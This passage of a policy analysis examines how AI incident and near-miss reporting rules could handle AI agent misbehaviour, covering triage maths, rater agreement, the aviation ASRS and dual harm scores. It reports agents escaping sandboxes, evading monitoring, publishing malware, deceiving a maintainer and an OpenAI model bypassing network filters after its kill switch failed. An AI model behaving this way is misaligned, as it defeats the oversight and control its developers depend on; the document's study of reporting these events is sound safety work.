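No AI-specific rule in the table clearly required either company to tell a regulator. The uncertain answers could change with new facts. If Anthropic's logs showed that the agent had hidden the package from the company's monitors, SB 53's rule on deception might apply, though someone would still have to show an increased risk of catastrophe. If one of the 15 systems had belonged to a hospital and stopped working, the EU definition would be much easier to meet.

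The package is also a hard case for the control test, because the agent could have believed it was following instructions. Anthropic had asked for an attack and told the model that nothing outside the simulation was real. But the agencies judge an action against the limits the operator set, including implicit ones, and publishing malware to the real internet was plainly outside the intended task. Their list of examples also covers weaknesses created by human error.

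A reporting deadline would not necessarily have made OpenAI notify Australia sooner. The 84 days are counted from the breach, but deadlines in California and New York start when the developer discovers an incident or has reason to believe one occurred. TechRadar describes another case, in which an Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the police in Philadelphia and the company didn't notice for 72 days. Even if that event had been reportable, California's 15-day deadline would have allowed a report as late as day 87, and New York's 72-hour deadline as late as day 75. In such cases, better monitoring would speed up reporting far more than a shorter deadline would.

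California and New York require reports to a state office rather than to the victim. Services Australia, which runs the portal, would not have learned from such a report that someone had accessed its files. Australia's privacy law can require an agency to notify people about a breach that is likely to cause them serious harm, even if no harm has occurred yet. But the duty falls on the organisation that holds the data, which can't assess a breach it doesn't know about.

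### One system and one occurrence

The rules are hardest to apply when many agents or many small events contribute to a harm. The Commission consulted on its draft guidance for Article 73 from 26 September to 7 November 2025 (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, 2025). In their response, Fernández Ashman and colleagues objected that the Commission had assumed a single occurrence and a single system in the draft.

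Fernández Ashman and colleagues argue that a cyberattack Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 would not clearly be reportable under the draft guidance, because the harm came from the combined effect of many tasks. Attackers linked to a state had divided their work into tasks that looked innocent, and Claude carried them out without access to the whole plan. Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidance to cover cumulative harm explicitly and to explain how users, researchers and whistleblowers can report incidents that no single provider can see.

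The problem also lies in the text of the EU AI Act. Article 3(49) refers to an incident or malfunctioning of "an AI system", while the OECD's definition covers a "series of events" and "one or more AI systems". The Commission could interpret the EU wording broadly, since "indirectly" leaves room for a system that was only one of several causes. But guidance can't change the Act, and a company that wanted to avoid reporting could cite the singular "an AI system".

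The criticism concerns the draft guidance, and a final version could address much of it in a few sentences. Because the high-risk rules were postponed, the Commission also has more time to make those changes before providers have to rely on the guidance.

Unless the rules require companies to group related actions into one incident, whether an event counts can depend on how the company divides it up. OpenAI could describe the Hugging Face attack as one serious incident or as thousands of separate actions, each of which may be too small to report.

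## Can near-miss reporting work when there are tens of thousands of events?

### What the companies were counting

The way a company divides up events matters even more when it has thousands of them. On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which a model had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The figure comes from unnamed sources. Models had got around safety restrictions, created message boards, hijacked websites, tried to avoid monitoring and escaped from sandboxes (closed test environments). Investigators know of no real-world harm from most of the episodes.

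The count includes failed attempts as well as successful ones, and internal tests as well as real use. Some of the tests resembled *red-teaming*, in which a company deliberately tries to make its own model misbehave. For example, in two evaluations, Anthropic chose tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 could not complete without escaping its sandbox, and the model tried to escape from or tamper with the sandbox in 1.5% of runs.

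The published accounts give no exact total, and they don't divide the episodes by company, severity or setting. It is also unclear whether an agent that takes ten forbidden actions in one run counts once or ten times. Suppose a company carries out 500,000 runs, and an evaluator would object to something in 4% of them. If the company counts every such run, it has 20,000 episodes. If it counts only break-ins at real organisations, it has about 11, assuming they occur at the rate Anthropic found in its review of 141,006 runs.

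The public record is much smaller. Manifold Security, which sells security for AI systems, keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. The ledger listed 59 incidents by 30 October, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Companies fully explained the root cause in 24% of cases and gave the exact model and version in 12%.

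Manifold decided what to include, and it has a commercial interest in showing that companies disclose too little. But the 70-day median may well be too low, because an incident enters the ledger only after someone discloses it. An incident from September 2026 could be on the October list only if someone disclosed it within about two months. Slower disclosures will raise the median later, but incidents that nobody discloses will never affect it.

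### Finding the grave events

Tens of thousands of events are too many to investigate fully, but they don't all need a full investigation. Hospitals and reporting schemes use *triage*, a quick first sort that decides which cases need attention soonest. The main test of triage is how many dangerous cases it misses.

Suppose a company has 30,000 episodes, and 30 of them are grave, meaning they could credibly have caused serious harm. A first reviewer, either a person or a program, misses 10% of the grave episodes and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The reviewer finds 27 grave episodes, misses three, and flags about 1,500 ordinary ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged episodes are grave. The table keeps the same proportion of grave episodes and varies the volume and the miss rate.

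| Episodes | Grave episodes | Missed at a 1% miss rate | Missed at 10% | Missed at 30% | Ordinary episodes flagged at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | about 500 |
| 30,000 | 30 | 0.3 | 3 | 9 | about 1,500 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1 | 10 | 30 | about 5,000 |

The investigators who examine the flagged episodes will make mistakes too. If they also miss 10% of the grave ones, the company with 30,000 episodes will overlook nearly three more, for a total of almost six.

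The company could instead have two reviewers read everything and send whatever either one flags to the next stage. If their errors were independent, the first stage would miss 0.3 grave episodes on average but flag about 2,900 ordinary ones. Two copies of the same AI model would probably miss many of the same episodes, so the second copy would help much less.

A random sample is a poor way to find rare events. If the company examined 1,000 of its 30,000 episodes at random, it would find one grave episode on average, with a 36% chance of finding none. Sampling is much better for measuring common behaviour. If agents tried to avoid monitoring in 20% of all episodes, the estimate from a sample of 1,000 would usually fall between 17.5% and 22.5%.

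Sampling can also test the triage. The first reviewer in the example dismisses about 28,500 episodes. If someone rechecks 1,000 of these at random and finds nothing grave, there could still be more than 80 grave episodes among the rest, at the 95% confidence level. To be equally confident that the reviewer had dismissed fewer than ten, they would have to recheck about 7,400, or roughly a quarter, and again find nothing grave. Rechecking a few hundred is therefore very weak evidence that a company's triage works.

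For routine episodes, a summary can replace individual reports. It could give the number of episodes of each type, the number of runs they came from and a few typical examples. This would show whether a behaviour was becoming more common without requiring 3,000 nearly identical forms. But a serious episode can easily be overlooked in a total, so the company needs a rule for which cases to report individually.

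Ranking events by the amount of damage would be a bad rule. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training got around network filters and contacted a public chatbot, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic "kill switch" then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours before engineers stopped it by hand. A rule that picks out every failed barrier would rank this event near the top, but a rule based on damage would rank it near the bottom because sending questions to a chatbot sounds trivial.

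Triage can only sort episodes that someone has already found. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was trying to understand "petabytes of agent activity logs". If a search of such logs misses a new kind of behaviour, even careful reviewers won't get the chance to assess it.

### Do raters agree about potential harm?

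The calculations above assume that everyone agrees on which episodes are grave. In the workplace study of minor injuries with serious potential, raters agreed more than 90% of the time. That sounds excellent, but two people can agree often by chance. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each call 21% of events potentially serious, the average share in that study, they would agree 67% of the time by chance alone (0.21² + 0.79²). Observed agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of about 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This is good agreement, but the raters still disagree a fair amount about which events are potentially serious.

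Correcting for chance agreement matters much more when events are rare. Two raters who each pick 1% of episodes at random will agree 98% of the time, because they both leave out nearly everything. Their kappa is zero, and they will almost never pick the same episode. If a developer reports 98% agreement on which episodes were grave, its raters may therefore be agreeing no more often than they would by chance.

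The workplace raters were also judging falls, vehicles and machinery, which have injured people in well-known ways for decades. Raters would probably agree less about AI agents, because nobody has much experience of how accidents involving them develop.

Raters who agree can still get the wrong answer from a poor scale. Some scales, like the one used at Veterans Affairs hospitals, are grids that combine a category for probability with one for severity. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, showed that such grids can put risks in the wrong order even when every input is correct.

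One of his examples uses a simple grid with two rows and two columns. Probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A risk is "low" if both values are low and "medium" if one is high. Consider two risks:

| | Probability | Severity | Probability × severity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.09 | Medium |
| Risk B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |

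Risk B is more than 50% larger, but the grid puts it below A. If every risk has a probability and a severity that add up to 0.75, as both of these do, every medium risk is smaller than every low one, so tossing a coin would be a better way to choose between them. Cox's warning applies most strongly where frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe, which is the usual pattern in incident data. He also found that typical matrices could correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

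A finer grid would reduce these errors but not remove them, because each box would still cover a range of values. It is better to record the estimates alongside the category, so that a reviewer can at least see that Risk B was close to the boundary on both measures.

Raters agree more easily when the scale is *anchored*, with a concrete description for each level. For example, "major" could mean that the code would have run on more than 1,000 outside machines. Raters then don't have to argue about what "major" means, although they may still disagree about that number of machines in a given case.

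More raters help as well. Let ρ be the reliability of one rater's scores, from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise). The reliability of the average of k raters is:

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, two raters give a reliability of 0.67, four give 0.80 and eight give 0.89, so the first few extra raters bring most of the benefit. For *A validated, reliable method of scoring the severity of medication errors* (1999), the British pharmacy researchers Bryony Dean and Nick Barber asked 30 doctors, nurses and pharmacists to score 50 medication errors from 0 to 10 for potential harm. They concluded that a reliable score required averaging the scores of at least four people.

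A company couldn't have four people rate all 30,000 episodes, but it could have them rate the few dozen most serious ones. Averaging their ratings only cancels out differences between individuals, though. If all four know that an event ended harmlessly and feel reassured by it, their average will be too low. Raters could avoid some of this bias by scoring the event before they learn how it ended.

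### Why a company might not report, or not look

A developer that reports a near miss may face fines, lawsuits and bad publicity, while a rival that keeps quiet faces none of them. Let F be the total cost of reporting, P the extra penalty for concealment and p the chance that someone else discovers the event. If the company considers only these costs, it will report when:

p(F + P) > F, or P > F(1 − p)/p

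If a concealed event has a 50% chance of being discovered, the penalty for concealment only has to exceed the cost of reporting. If the chance is 5%, the penalty has to be more than 19 times that cost. The chance is probably low for near misses, because they leave no injured person to complain and no broken service for outsiders to notice. A penalty large enough to get disasters reported may therefore be too small to get near misses reported.

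The formula also suggests a solution, because as F approaches zero, even a small penalty for concealment is enough. A regulator could promise not to punish companies for near misses they report promptly, while still punishing them for hiding one. Damage to a company's reputation is harder to remove, but keeping the reports confidential would reduce it.

Penalties can also discourage a company from looking for problems. The more it tests its models, the more bad behaviour it finds and has to explain. Because the deadlines in California and New York run from discovery, poor monitoring can delay the duty to report indefinitely. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, cites research on how firms that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. A regulator can counter this by requiring a minimum level of testing and logging,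 and by asking how many runs a company made as well as what went wrong.

Compulsory reporting can still improve conduct. Wei and Heim cite a study which found that consumer complaints about identity theft fell by 10.1% on average in US states that required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general. But the wording of the rules mattered. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

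Companies can also report an event but play it down. Anthropic said its three intrusions into real organisations were closer to an operational failure than a model alignment failure, because its staff had wrongly told the models they had no internet access. That reading is reasonable, but it is also the most favourable to the product. Anthropic's launch page for Opus 5.5 similarly describes all of the model's attempts to get around boundaries as low-severity. The ratings may be right, but a buyer has no easy way to check them.

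Companies also have reasons to exaggerate. A frightening story can make a model seem capable, or strengthen the case for regulation that smaller competitors would struggle to afford. A cautious legal department may report everything, which makes the serious cases harder to find. All of this can happen without dishonesty, since people can easily persuade themselves of a convenient interpretation. Outside raters with access to the logs would help with both problems. According to Mills, Anthropic has commissioned a third-party safety organisation to examine its models' behaviour.

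### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (Hooey, 2021) recounts that United told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

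The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by creating a voluntary reporting scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA arranged for NASA to run it because NASA doesn't regulate airlines and can't punish pilots. ASRS began in April 1976, and anyone involved in aviation can send it a report.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read every report within five working days and decide how urgent it is. They combine reports about the same event and may phone a reporter. They then remove identifying details, return the part of the form with the reporter's name, and destroy the original. The analysts are pilots and former controllers and mechanics, and NASA doesn't allow them to work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

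The FAA promises not to ask NASA for reports, and its rules forbid it to use them to punish anyone, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. It may still hear about a violation from another source. In that case it can make a formal finding against the pilot, but FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
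- it did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years;
- the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Because the waiver excludes accidents, the outcome still matters. If two pilots make the same honest mistake and one crashes, only the pilot who didn't crash can get the waiver. This makes sense for a scheme for learning from near misses, because an accident will have its own investigation anyway.

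The scheme has kept working despite the volume of reports. It received 106,087 in 2023, or about 408 per working day. At that rate, it would get through 30,000 in less than four months. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Its analysts had issued more than 8,150 alerts to people who could fix a problem, or about one for every 280 reports.

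However, a report to ASRS is usually a short account by a person who understood what happened and thought it was worth reporting. An agent's log can be enormous, and perhaps nobody has understood it yet. The aviation figures show that a small expert staff can sort many reports, but not that anyone can find the important events in petabytes of logs.

There is good evidence that ASRS gets hazards fixed. After a crew reported that a chart gave an altitude of 2,000 feet instead of 3,000, the publisher corrected it. After another report, Los Angeles International Airport agreed to repaint and enlarge a marking that was hard to see in bad weather. NASA also says that ASRS reports considerably influenced the 1981 rule banning unnecessary cockpit conversation at critical moments.

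The evidence that near-miss reporting prevents crashes is weaker. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have improved too. Thousands of alerts have probably prevented some accidents, but NASA acknowledges that the number is unknowable.

The reports are also a biased sample. Pilots often file them to qualify for the waiver, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA. Mistakes that could lead to someone losing their licence are therefore probably over-represented, and hazards that nobody could be blamed for may be missing. The totals also rise and fall with the amount of flying. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet, so the drop does not mean that flying became 39% safer. Charles Billings, who helped to develop the scheme, thought it was valuable for studying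 the stories people sent in, not for "counting adverse events".

### What AI developers lack

The aviation scheme has been hard to copy, even for NASA, which runs it. NASA also runs a scheme for reporting close calls on US railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022, and some later left because they considered it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation scheme will transfer easily to AI, where several of the conditions it depends on are missing.

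Pilots have a personal reason to report, because filing a form within 10 days can protect their licence. AI engineers don't need a licence, and any legal penalty would usually fall on their employer. Unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions. Pilots are also at risk themselves, because they are aboard the aircraft they report on, while the people at risk from an AI agent may work for a company that doesn't know about the test.

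Airlines share airports, air traffic control and often the same models of aircraft, so a warning from one is immediately useful to the rest. AI developers compete to build different systems and keep many details secret. A useful report about an agent might have to reveal how its developer trained it.

The condition that a violation must be inadvertent would also be hard to apply. AISI did not intend its agents to deceive a software maintainer, but it deliberately switched off the filters and connected the agents to the internet. Whoever drafts a waiver for AI developers would have to decide whether it covers decisions like that.

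A neutral recipient is the easiest condition to meet. One of the centres that would receive voluntary reports under the US agencies' October guidance is at NIST, which isn't a regulator. But the guidance can't prevent other authorities from using the same facts to punish a company. *That Was Close! Reward Reporting of Cybersecurity "Near Misses"*, which proposes a similar scheme for cybersecurity, identifies civil and regulatory liability as obstacles to learning.

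### Choosing a design for AI

Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They reduced the differences to seven choices.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Goal | Learning from events, or holding someone accountable |
| Who sends and receives reports | Companies, employees, users, victims, outsiders, governments |
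| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights |
| How far the risk has materialised | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or compulsory |
| Identity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing information, publishing it, an audit or regulatory action |

The fourth choice determines whether people can use a scheme to learn from harm that did not occur. Wei and Heim use "hazard" more narrowly than the OECD, to mean a flaw in the system itself. The flaw becomes a *situation* when the system is used in an environment where the flaw matters. In AISI's tests, the hazard was that the model would deceive people to complete a task. The situation began when AISI connected the model to the internet without filters. The refused pull request was the near miss. If it had been approved and had damaged someone's computers, it would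 have been a harm event.

These stages need different reporters. An outside researcher may discover a flaw before it has affected anyone, while only the operator may know about a near miss during a test. Wei and Heim suggest that flaws may need a separate reporting channel from incidents, and they warn that ordinary product complaints could overwhelm that channel.

In the industries they studied, compulsory reporting generally covers serious harm, while near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary. They also found broad agreement that people who report their own near misses should not be punished for them. This is partly for a practical reason, since learning from mistakes depends on people speaking freely, whereas punishing companies requires names, evidence and a regulator. Few systems serve both purposes well, so an AI scheme might need two channels with different rules.

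One reason to include near misses is that there are so many of them. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. They also cite research in which reducing near misses reduced harm, but the mining data suggest that this depends heavily on which near misses a company reduces. A scheme that rewarded developers for lower totals could just lead them to report fewer near misses.

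The threshold for reporting has to be clear as well as sensible. US car makers, faced with vague rules about safety defects, denied that defects existed or that they affected safety, and one later recalled its vehicles for the problem it had denied. But a threshold that is too low will produce more reports than reviewers can handle. For urgent cases, Wei and Heim favour reporting in stages, which the EU AI Act already allows.

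No single reporter is likely to see the whole of an AI incident. In the refused pull request case, AISI had the agents' logs, the maintainer had the messages pressing for approval, and GitHub had the records of the invented accounts. The FAA also draws on several sources to learn of an estimated 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten other systems contribute. Air traffic control staff supply only 7% of the reports and add useful details to another 7% that someone else had sent.

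## How should a standard combine realised and potential harm?

Once a regulator has the facts about an event, it must decide how to respond. It could consider only the harm that occurred, give the event a single score combining realised and potential harm, or score the two separately and attach different duties to each.

### Three designs

Counting only realised harm is the simplest option. A death or a destroyed database is usually easy to establish, so a company can tell whether it has to report an event, and a court can check the company's decision. The rule also produces few reports. Most of the reporting duties in the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act work this way.

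The AI industry has argued for narrow duties. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) is a set of workshop slides from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. The forum recommends defining incident reporting precisely. It warns against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis, and against information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties. The slides don't cover near misses, but a precise rule is much easier to write for deaths than for deaths that could have happened. The main objection to a rule limited to realised harm is that regulators would often learn of a dangerous fault only after it had hurt someone.

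A standard could instead give each event one score, set by the worse of its realised and potential harm. The nuclear industry's INES scale uses a version of this rule, and the Betsy Lehman Center recommends it to hospitals. The public gets a single number, and an event that could have caused serious harm scores high even if luck prevented the harm.

On a consistent scale, however, potential harm will nearly always be the worse of the two, because an event that did a certain amount of damage could clearly have done that much. The rule then amounts to scoring potential harm alone. Realised harm changes the result only if raters underestimated what was possible, or if the scale caps near misses, as INES does at Level 3. A single score also can't show whether there are any victims, since an event that killed 20 people would get the same score as one that could have killed 20.

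The third design keeps two scores. The score for realised harm determines compensation and notice to victims, while the score for potential harm determines investigation and correction. Aviation comes closest to this. European authorities score the risk of an occurrence regardless of how it ended, and international rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame, as Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) note in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. Compensation is a separate matter. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies similarly report harm to the AI Office but consider near misses in their own risk reviews.

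Scoring realised and potential harm separately takes more work and leads to more arguments, mostly about the potential-harm score. A company could also publicise whichever score was lower. Nor can duties be divided perfectly between the two scores, because people who are still in danger need a warning before they are harmed. If an agent had planted malicious code in a program and nobody had yet triggered it, the duty to warn users would have to depend on the potential harm.

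### The training run of 20 September 2026

The OpenAI model that contacted a public chatbot during training did almost no damage, so the three designs give very different results for this incident. According to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), the model's task was to find information about a person from biographical details and clues in a blog post. OpenAI intended it to search only a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, the model tried to contact other search engines directly, but failed. It then found a gap in the network restrictions.

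*Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access* (Doan) reports that the model sent the chatbot at least 20 queries, including "What is the capital of France". *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the most exact timeline, and puts the alert about 12 minutes after the first successful query.

| Barrier | What happened |
|---|---|
| Network restrictions | Failed, although the first direct requests to search engines did not get through |
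| Automated monitoring | Held, with an alert after about 12 minutes |
| Acknowledgement by staff | Held, three minutes after the alert |
| Automatic stop | Failed |
| Manual stop | Worked, but only after about two and a half hours |
| Penalty during training | Worked, but it only discourages the behaviour in future and can't stop a run |

OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the run was safe, assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Only the second assumption was correct.

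The potential severity depends on what else the model could have done with the connection, which is unclear from the published accounts. Two and a half hours is long enough for a problem to grow. In July, agents on OpenAI's improvised message board posted 1,188 messages in the first three hours. But OpenAI's account of September describes one agent asking a chatbot questions, not a large group attacking a company.

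The illustrative scores below run from 0 (no harm) to 5 (catastrophe). Only the assumption about the connection changes from row to row.

| What the connection allowed | Realised harm alone | Worse of the two | Two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions to a chatbot | 0 | 2 | 0 realised, 2 potential |
| Sending confidential data out as well | 0 | 3 | 0 realised, 3 potential |
| Attacking outside systems as well | 0 | 4 | 0 realised, 4 potential |

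If a score of 3 required an investigation, whether OpenAI had to investigate would depend on this one assumption. The first design gives a stable result only because it leaves the assumption out. Engineers could probably check the assumption within days by testing the same connection in isolation, so a regulator could accept a provisional score and set a date for revising it.

Under the first design, OpenAI would have no duties. Under the second, the event could score 4, the same as an attack that had actually destroyed several companies' records. Using two scores gives the most sensible result of the three. OpenAI would owe nobody compensation but would have to find out why the automatic stop failed and fix it, and nobody would have to classify 20 questions to a chatbot as a disaster.

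### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested how a more detailed standard would handle real events. They designed a procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, using criteria that recur in the rules of several industries. They began with 27 possible criteria and kept eight:

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did an AI system help to cause the event? |
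| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude this area, such as military use? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did a model's weights leak, or did its developer lose control? |
| 4. Pattern | Does the event share a root cause with other recent ones? |
| 5. Harm | Has a recognised kind of harm reached Level 4 (severe) or Level 5 (catastrophic)? |
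| 6. Spread | Does containing the event require countries to work together? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a fault that affects other systems or countries? |

Each event is classified as *escalate*, which means that countries need to coordinate, *alert*, which means that they should share information or offer support, or *discard*, which means that no international response is necessary. An event that meets the third criterion is escalated immediately, whether or not anyone has confirmed harm. Other events generally have to cause severe harm across borders to be escalated. The near-miss criterion leads only to an alert, so a near miss can be escalated only if it is on the list for immediate escalation.

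Gomez and colleagues then worked through ten cases and varied the details to see when the result would change.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Grok users created sexualised deepfakes, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour | Escalate |
| Security researchers found an exposed database at Moltbook | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
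| An agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged ricin plot | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-generated fake news | Escalate |
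| A network of more than 280 websites planted Russian disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |

The procedure worked best for sudden, severe events in which the AI system's role was clear. The deepfake and psychological harm cases are less convincing than they appear in the table. Gomez and colleagues report that adding up many small harms made both serious enough to escalate, but that neither reached Level 4 in any single category under the scale's own descriptions. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the scale has no way of combining them. The decision to escalate therefore seems to have depended on judgement that isn't in the written criteria.

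Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, is a clearer case of low realised and high potential severity. Researchers got into its database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which work like passwords for software. Gomez and colleagues rated the realised severity at 2 to 3, and the potential severity at 4 to 5 if someone had exploited the tokens. A standard with two scores would fit this case well. The realised score would require Moltbook to tell the people whose addresses had leaked, and the potential score would require it to replace the tokens and find the cause of the leak.

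Ricin is a deadly poison, and a model's help in making it would meet the third criterion. But nobody had confirmed that AI played any part in the alleged plot, and the accused already knew some toxicology, so the case failed the first criterion, was not assessed against the third, and went to the bottom group. If a developer's logs had shown that a model gave real help, it would have gone to the top group.

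This result is defensible, because the authorities had already stopped the plot and an international AI body couldn't keep every crime open in case a chatbot was involved. Still, not knowing whether one was involved is a poor reason to discard a case with such high potential severity. Under a better rule, the body would put the case on hold for a fixed period and ask the main developers to search their logs.

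### Why current rules miss serious events

Gomez and colleagues identify four features of current rules that lead officials to miss serious events:

- Most duties require confirmed harm, even for dangers that a developer can see only before the harm occurs. A company may know that its model gave someone instructions for a weapon but never learn what that person did next.
- The rules assess each incident separately, so thousands of small harms may never add up to a reportable one.
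- Some legal thresholds are hard to test. A developer can't easily determine from its own data whether it has infringed a fundamental right. California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries is easy to test, but misses a breach that does moderate harm to 10,000 people.
- The rules assume that an incident has a beginning and an end, which some continuing harms do not have.

They trace all four to a chain of dependence. A trigger needs agreed definitions, and definitions are useful only if someone has the data to apply them. A better trigger may therefore not be enough. For example, a rule about psychological harm would achieve little if companies measured that harm differently or not at all.

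For continuing harms, Gomez and colleagues borrow the idea of a *tolerance* from finance. Banks always lose some money to fraud, so they escalate when losses exceed an agreed level. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Many of them would have had these problems anyway, so the figure doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. A sudden rise in the rate would be more informative than the total.

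OpenAI has already published similar rates for model behaviour. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI detected notes about hiding mistakes or misaligned behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. A tolerance of 0.5% would have required action for GPT-5.6 Sol but not for GPT-6 Astra. However, a tolerance makes the starting level look acceptable. Regulators would also need an absolute limit, because if they reacted only to increases, a company with a high but steady rate would never have to explain it.

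The study has other limits. Its ten cases can't represent every kind of AI risk, other assessors might have made different judgements, and it covers regulation only as of April 2026. All ten events were already prominent, so the study provides very little evidence of how many trivial events the criteria would escalate by mistake. Gomez and colleagues wrote the criteria, chose the cases and decided whether the results were right, without an independent list of correct answers. They suggest exercises with a wider range of assessors as a next step.

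### Triggers that don't wait for harm

Gomez and colleagues modelled the list for immediate escalation, a set of *pre-harm triggers*, on the International Health Regulations. These rules require countries to tell the World Health Organization about even a single case of certain diseases, including smallpox, SARS and new types of influenza in people. For other outbreaks, officials ask whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it is likely to spread internationally, and whether it is likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade. They must notify the organisation if the answer to at least two of these four questions is yes.

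Officials should respond to a single case of smallpox, even though the patient may do little harm to anyone else. Smallpox no longer occurs naturally, so one case means that something has gone badly wrong, and waiting for more would waste time they could use to contain it. A laboratory can also confirm the disease without predicting how many people will die.

Gomez and colleagues argue that an AI trigger is justified under similar conditions: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is highly likely without action, and nobody can see both the dangerous event and its consequences. The theft of a powerful model's weights could meet all three. The developer may notice the theft, but it can't see what the thief does with the model, and nobody can take back every copy.

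"Loss of developer control" is much harder to define than smallpox. On 20 September, OpenAI's model was doing something its developer had forbidden and the automatic stop didn't work, but staff could still end the run and eventually did. The procedure would escalate the event internationally if two and a half hours without a working automatic stop counts as loss of control; otherwise, the most likely result is an alert. A trigger would be easier to apply if it were defined by observable facts, such as an agent making an unauthorised outside connection and continuing for more than 30 minutes after an alert.

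The NIS2 Directive, a European cybersecurity law covering essential and important services such as energy, healthcare and transport, treats an incident as significant if it "has caused or is capable of causing" severe operational disruption or financial loss. It has a similar test for considerable damage to other people. An organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident.

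The phrase "capable of causing" brings potential harm into a binding reporting duty, but something must already have compromised the organisation's data or services. If an attacker takes over a power company's control system and is removed before changing anything, the company probably has to report it. If a filter blocks the attacker at the start, the event is a near miss, which the company can report voluntarily. An AI law could copy this wording with few changes, and it would then cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face even if staff had stopped it early. But a company could still argue that the refused pull request had compromised nothing.

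### Joining small incidents together

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which requires banks, insurers and similar companies to report major technology incidents, also covers repeated smaller ones. The thresholds for a major incident include effects on more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, a duration of over 24 hours, effects in at least two member states, and costs above €100,000. A company must also treat recurring incidents as one major incident if they happen at least twice in six months, appear to have the same root cause and would together qualify as one.

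Suppose a bank's payment system fails five times in four months because of the same faulty software, and each failure affects a different group of 25,000 clients. No single failure passes the threshold of 100,000 clients, but together they affect 125,000. If the failures affected the same 25,000 clients each time, the total would be 25,000, even though each client was affected five times.

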